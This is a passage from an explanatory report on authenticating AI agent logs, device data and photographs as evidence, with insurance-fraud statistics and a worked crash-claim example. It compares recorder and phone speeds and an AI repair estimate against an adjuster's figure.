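The certificate would probably authenticate the log, but the first driver's lawyer would see from the hidden instructions that the agent never looked for older recalls. The injured driver should search the database herself for every year and obtain a certified copy of the result. She would then not need to offer the agent's answer. In a criminal case, the engineer should testify about the re-run, and the crash analyst should testify about the test drives.

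If the garage ran the model on its own computer, there may be no provider to supply these records, but an examiner may be able to reconstruct some of them. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) identifies model manifests, settings and prompt histories that three popular programs leave on a user's computer.

### What engineering cannot fix

Engineers can bind a time into signed data, require revocation checks, renew signatures and preserve a model with its inputs. They can also make deletions visible and connect an agent's log to a second one. None of these measures ensures that an output is true. If the recall database lacks an entry, every hash, signature, attestation and proof in the record can be valid while the answer is wrong. A measured error rate gives the court some reason to believe an answer, but only for kinds of questions that have known answers.

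A log also cannot show what a person understood. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a click on "approve" in an agent's own chat window from a permission that a separate server issued beforehand for an email with a particular recipient and attachment. The permission is much better evidence that somebody authorised the email, though that person may not have read the attachment.

Other gaps require contracts or court orders. A customer can require its provider to name a custodian and keep old versions, and a judge can order supervised access. The garage should settle the contract terms when it buys the agent, before a dispute begins.

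### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* argues for narrowly drawn search warrants because prompt histories can be more revealing than a diary. A provider that kept every conversation for ten years would expose millions of people to leaks and broad subpoenas for the sake of a few lawsuits. As a compromise, *Mandato* proposes logging hashes of sensitive values so that somebody can disclose the originals later. As with single speed readings, the software should add a secret random number before hashing a short value such as a name. A hash can't restore a deleted prompt, so the user has to keep a copy.

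A sensible policy would keep hashes, version numbers and settings for ten years, but delete personal content much sooner unless someone asks the provider to preserve it. Hidden instructions are easier to keep because thousands of runs may share the same text, and the provider can store each version once.

Trade secrecy justifies limits on who sees a model's parameters, and an expert can re-run the model on the provider's premises without copying them. It is a weaker reason to withhold hidden instructions. The first driver needs to know about the garage agent's five-year rule, even if a competitor might learn something from it. A protective order can limit disclosure to the lawyers and experts.

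Storing text records and the model is fairly inexpensive. A service that handles a million runs a day, with a 50 KB text record for each, would produce about 18 terabytes a year. Seven years of records would fit on seven 20-terabyte hard drives, before backups. A model with 235 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 470 gigabytes, which is less than ten days of records. Video inputs take far more space, and the provider must also keep software and chips that can run the old model.

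### People whose devices sign nothing

Better provenance could favour those who can afford it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *How Forensic Photonics verifies digital evidence with Content Credentials* describes a fingerprint camera for police that adds a C2PA signature to each picture. At the time of the interview, a sheriff's department in Wisconsin had one and a crime laboratory in Orlando was trying one, but neither used the signing feature as standard practice. Forensic Photonics' co-founder says that C2PA lets a court be "absolutely certain" that an image is unaltered, but C2PA has known weaknesses that make this claim too strong. If jurors believed him, they might also distrust a defendant's unsigned photograph from an old phone.

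A model jury instruction by Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva could add to that disadvantage. It invites jurors to consider whether a recording has a verifiable manifest, but gives no guidance on recordings without one. A judge who uses it should add that a missing manifest is not, by itself, evidence of fabrication.

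## A disputed insurance claim worked through

Insurers settle most arguments about crash data and damage photographs before a judge sees them. A claims handler looks at much the same material as a court but doesn't apply the rules of evidence, so a file that satisfies the handler may not be enough for a trial.

### How insurers use device data and images

Telematics insurers collect driving data from a box in the car or an app on the driver's phone. They use it to set premiums and, after a crash, to check speed, braking and position. Connected-home devices provide similar evidence in property claims. A leak sensor under a sink can show when water reached it, and a doorbell camera may show who came to the door before a burglary. If a leak sensor raised no alarm, that is some evidence against a flood, provided its battery and connection were working.

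Photographs from claimants have replaced many in-person inspections. According to VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a vendor's audit of published fraud statistics, US insurers based their estimates on photographs in 26.4 per cent of repairable motor claims in 2025. An appraiser completes 15 to 20 estimates a day from photographs, compared with three or four when travelling to the cars. But an appraiser who visits a car also sees that the damage is on that car, at the place and on the date of the inspection, and a photograph doesn't establish any of this by itself.

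Some insurers try to recover that assurance with a capture app, which opens the phone's camera and does not accept pictures from the gallery. The app records the time and location when the claimant takes the picture, and signs it before anyone can edit it. A claimant can still photograph an image on a screen. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests a live video inspection in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to aim the camera, or several photographs from different angles with an object for scale.

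Other software estimates the cost of repairs. A trained model labels the damaged parts in the photographs and predicts whether each needs repair or replacement, then a program adds the price of parts and labour. The photographs don't show hidden damage, such as damage behind a bumper, so the model has to infer it from what is visible.

### How many claim photographs are false

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of claim photographs that are altered or AI-generated. VentaVid reviewed 18 insurance markets and found no measurement of it. It traced a popular statistic, that 20 to 30 per cent of claims contain AI-altered media, to two blog posts. Both credited a third company's publication that is no longer available.

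Insurers do publish totals for fraud of every kind. Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, reports that members of the Association of British Insurers detected 93,900 fraudulent claims in 2025, of which 51,900 were motor claims worth £625 million. The total value rose from £1.18 billion in 2024 to £1.34 billion in 2025, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. According to VentaVid, the association counts a claim when the evidence makes fraud more likely than not and the claim has had an outcome, such as a refusal or an admission. The values are the amounts claimed, so a £40,000 claim that would have settled for £12,000 adds £40,000 to the total.

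Individual insurers count fraud differently. Aviva (2026) reports more than 18,400 "suspect" claims worth £233 million in 2025, from its own analysis. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) reports 4,359 bogus claims over 12 months. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* puts detected fraud at £86.8 million in 2025, up 71 per cent, and attributes part of the rise to better detection. Aviva and Admiral say they are seeing more AI-altered images, but neither gives a number.

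The nearest measurements in VentaVid's audit are much narrower:

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% of 768,000 US claim images (Verisk, 2023) | Images that appeared more than once | All other manipulation, including AI |
| 5% of rejected claims in Sweden in 2022 | Rejections involving manipulated receipts or images | Fakes that nobody detected; any separate figure for AI |
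| A 300% rise at Allianz UK, from 2021/22 to 2022/23 | Cases in which someone used a photo-editing app on a genuine picture, video or document | The number of cases; deepfakes, although later articles describe the figure as a rise in them |

Even a single company can change how it labels an edit. Allianz UK (2026) describes a case in which fraudsters took a picture of someone's van from social media, added a crack to the bumper, and submitted it with a false invoice for about £1,000. The company now calls the crack an AI edit, but this appears to be the same case it publicised in 2024 as an example of the use of photo-editing apps. A trend drawn from such examples may partly reflect a change in wording.

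Verisk, which sells detection tools, surveyed 300 US claims professionals for its *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). Of these, 99 per cent said they had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents, and 66 per cent thought such fraud often or very often escaped detection. The first figure includes anyone who has seen even one altered receipt in a career, so it doesn't show how common such documents are, and the second measures opinion.

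Insurers can also mistake genuine footage for AI-generated footage. *Woodgate & Clark’s Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports an investigator's concern that people are dismissing real footage. The insurers' releases give no figure for these errors either, although the errors harm honest claimants.

### Why a good claims decision may fail in court

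A claims handler can act on weak evidence when the next step is cheap. If a $200 inspection has a 10 per cent chance of cutting $2,300 from a repair bill, it saves $230 on average, which is more than it costs. The insurer is right to send someone, even though it would lose at trial with only a 10 per cent suspicion.

Refusing to pay is riskier. Debevoise notes that many property policies are void if the insured intentionally misrepresents a material fact, but the insurer has to show that the misrepresentation was intentional and the fact material. If the insurer refuses a partly genuine claim, the policyholder may also sue for bad faith and seek damages beyond the policy. Insurers without firm proof of fraud therefore often pay the amount they accept and refuse the rest.

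An examiner can prove that someone edited a picture, but it is hard to prove from the file that the person meant to deceive. In Verisk's consumer survey, 52 per cent thought it acceptable to adjust brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 13 per cent thought it acceptable to create a picture of damage that never happened. More than half of the claims professionals believed that at least half of policyholders who alter photographs or documents don't realise it may be fraud.

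According to figures VentaVid reproduces from Italy's insurance regulator, 613,728 motor liability claims carried at least one fraud indicator in 2024. Insurers investigated 292,170 claims, and there were 2,938 criminal complaints and 29 convictions. Many of those convictions will concern claims from earlier years, and prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil court requires. Even so, an indicator is little more than a reason to look at a claim.

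At trial, the claimant must prove her loss on the balance of probabilities. A party who alleges fraud must prove it, and some US states require clear and convincing evidence. The handler's notes may not be admissible as ordinary business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as such a record because its main use was in litigation, and an insurer's investigation file may face the same objection.

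Scores from detection software have a similar problem. Of the professionals Verisk surveyed, 58 per cent said their companies used general consumer tools to detect AI images. A flag from one of these tools is a fair reason to ask for the original file. In *86% fake*, Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon (2026) expect a proprietary detector that gives a score without an audit trail to be challenged in court under Rule 702.

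Evidence can also be good enough for an insurer to pay a claim but not to recover the money later. An insurer may pay its own customer based on three emailed photographs, then try to recover the money from the other driver. By then, a garage has repaired the car and the customer has replaced the phone, so the crash data and original photo files may be lost. An insurer that expects to seek recovery should get the original files and download the crash recorder's data before it authorises repairs.

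Some recordings are convincing in both settings. Aviva describes a staged collision that led to injury and hire-car claims of £470,000. The case collapsed after video showed that none of the witnesses in court had been at the scene. Disputing the video's timestamp would probably not have rebutted that evidence.

### An invented claim

This example is invented. A woman driving on a road with a 60 km/h limit hit a van that had pulled out of a side road. She claims her repair costs from the van owner's insurer. The insurer accepts that the van driver should have waited, but says she was speeding and should bear 20 per cent of the loss.

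Her car's crash recorder shows 61 km/h one second before impact. The insurer downloaded the data with her written consent, because the federal Driver Privacy Act of 2015 treats it as the car owner's property. She relies on a telematics app on her phone, which shows 57 km/h for the same moment, though its clock may be up to two seconds off. She also has a signed close-up photograph of her damaged bumper. Her garage's AI tool estimates the repair at $8,400, while the insurer's adjuster estimates $6,100.

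She receives $8,400 if she wins every point and $4,880 (80 per cent of $6,100) if the insurer does. They are therefore arguing about $3,520, which is less than a crash analyst might charge to testify. The insurer could sensibly pay the $4,880 now.

If they cannot agree on the rest, she will sue the van's owner, and his insurer will handle his defence. The claim is far too small for a federal court to hear merely because the parties live in different states, so the table assumes a state court with the same evidence rules as the federal courts. A small claims court might consider every item without a certificate. England's small claims track, which takes most claims up to £10,000, does not apply the strict rules of evidence.

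| Item, and who offers it | What it proves | What is missing | What the other side should request | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder, 61 km/h (van owner) | The speed the car indicated about a second before impact | Her speed before she braked | All five seconds, the brake entries, and the raw file with its hash | Admissible with written certifications; accuracy goes to weight |
| Phone app, 57 km/h (claimant) | A speed at some moment within two seconds of the stated time | A dependable time | Raw positions, satellite times and motion-sensor data | Admissible with a certification from the app's operator, but weak against the recorder |
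| Signed photograph (claimant) | The protected parts have not changed since signing | Where she took it | The original file and the pictures taken before and after it | Admissible on her testimony; the location data needs separate support |
| AI estimate, $8,400 (claimant) | The tool returned this figure, if someone can vouch for the printout | The parts and hours, the model version and an error rate | The input photographs, the settings and every run | Probably inadmissible to prove the cost, unless an expert supports it |
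| Adjuster's estimate, $6,100 (van owner) | One appraiser's opinion | Any inspection behind the bumper | His notes, photographs, parts prices and hourly rate | Admissible if he testifies and qualifies as an expert |

### Reconciling the two speeds

The readings differ by 4 km/h, or 1.11 metres per second. A car braking at 5 m/s² loses that much speed in 1.11 ÷ 5 = 0.22 seconds. Both readings are correct if the phone took its reading 0.22 seconds after the recorder did, and the phone's clock may be wrong by nine times that amount.

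The phone's clock is too inaccurate for its speed reading to confirm or contradict the recorder's. Two seconds of braking at this rate reduces speed by 36 km/h. If the phone recorded 57 km/h two seconds before the recorder showed 61, and she was braking throughout, she had slowed to 21 by the time of the recorder's reading. If the phone's reading came at the moment of impact, she had been doing 75 a second earlier. The phone's reading is therefore consistent with any speed from 21 to 75 km/h at the time of the recorder's reading.

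The braking explanation could also hurt the claimant, because if she was already braking at 61 km/h, she had been going faster. Half a second of braking at the same rate reduces speed by 9 km/h, so she may have been travelling at 70 km/h when she started to brake. If she had not yet braked, a small clock error makes no difference, and one device is wrong by 4 km/h. The recorder's permitted error accounts for 1 km/h of that, and tyre wear like that in the junction crash would explain about another 1 km/h.

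Both sides should therefore ask for the earlier readings instead of arguing about 61 and 57. If the recorder shows 70 half a second before, with the brakes just coming on, she was about 24 metres from the van when she started to brake. She hit it at 43 km/h. If she had braked at the same point from 60, she would have reached it at about 23 km/h, or missed it if the van had cleared the lane. That would support the insurer's argument that her speed added to the damage. A steady 61 would barely support that argument, since the recorder's tolerance alone could mean she was driving at the limit.

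An analyst can line up the two devices without relying on either clock, because both registered the crash. The recorder times its readings back from the impact, and the phone's motion sensor data should show a sharp spike at the impact. The phone's speed one second before the spike is therefore its speed at nearly the right moment, apart from any delay in processing the satellite signal. The app's operator may delete the raw data and keep only a trip summary, so the claimant should ask for the raw data at once.

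### Connecting the photograph to the crash

The insurer suspects that the claimant cracked her bumper in a car park a week earlier. A valid manifest does little to show where the damage happened, because anyone can edit the location her phone recorded without invalidating the signature. It helps her more if the insurer alleges that somebody added the crack with AI, as in the Allianz UK van case.

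The claimant can supply the missing fact herself by testifying that she took the picture at the junction before the tow truck came. The insurer should then ask for the pictures taken just before and after it. A wider shot showing the van's number plate would make the location data almost irrelevant. The claimant should ask for the van driver's photographs and any dashcam footage, and have someone check her bumper for paint from the van before the garage replaces it.

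If her testimony is all she has, the judge should still admit the photograph. The jury can decide whether the damage is new. Her lawyer should not present the map position as certified by the phone.

### The two repair estimates

The garage's printout gives a single figure of $8,400. If the claimant submits it and says the tool is widely used, a judge could reasonably exclude it, since a person offering the same opinion would have to qualify as an expert. She would do better to call a mechanic who has inspected the car and can defend a figure of his own. He may mention that he used the tool, as long as his opinion doesn't depend on it.

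The adjuster has an advantage because he saw the car and can answer questions about it. His written estimate alone would be hearsay if the van's owner offered it to prove the cost. He didn't remove the bumper, so he may have missed damage that the tool correctly flagged. If he testifies, the claimant's lawyer can ask who pays him, because Rule 411 lets a party mention insurance to show a witness's bias.

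### If the tool had kept a full run record

A record with the minimum fields for the garage's recall check would let the parties examine how the $8,400 was calculated. Here it shows $4,000 for parts and 40 hours of labour at $110 an hour, while the adjuster's notes show $2,500 for parts and 40 hours at $90. The whole difference comes from the hourly rate and a $1,500 radar sensor behind the bumper.

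| | Labour at $90 an hour | Labour at $110 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor works | $6,100 | $6,900 |
| Sensor is broken | $7,600 | $8,400 |

The input photographs do not show the sensor. The tool used the dent in front of the sensor to predict that it was broken. The record also lists an earlier run, in which the garage used photographs from another angle and the tool returned a figure of $6,900 that did not include the sensor. The garage gave the claimant only the higher figure, and the van owner's lawyer will ask why.

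The record also includes tests of the tool on 500 cars with front-end damage. Its estimate exceeded the final bill by 35 per cent or more in 15 cases, or 3 per cent. If the true cost here is $6,100, the tool's estimate was 38 per cent too high, which would be an unusual error. The tests help the claimant less than this suggests, because trained staff took the photographs and the results don't separate out cars whose sensors were out of sight.

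With this material, an expert could explain what the tool did and how often it goes wrong, and a judge would probably let the expert present the estimate. The jury would also hear about the $6,900 run. Without an expert, the record would prove how the tool reached $8,400, but the judge would still have the same reason to exclude the estimate as proof of the cost.

It may be most useful for settling the claim. A mechanic can remove the bumper and test the sensor, and the parties can call local garages to ask their rates. If the sensor is broken and the going rate is $90, the repair costs $7,600, which differs from both the tool's estimate and the adjuster's.
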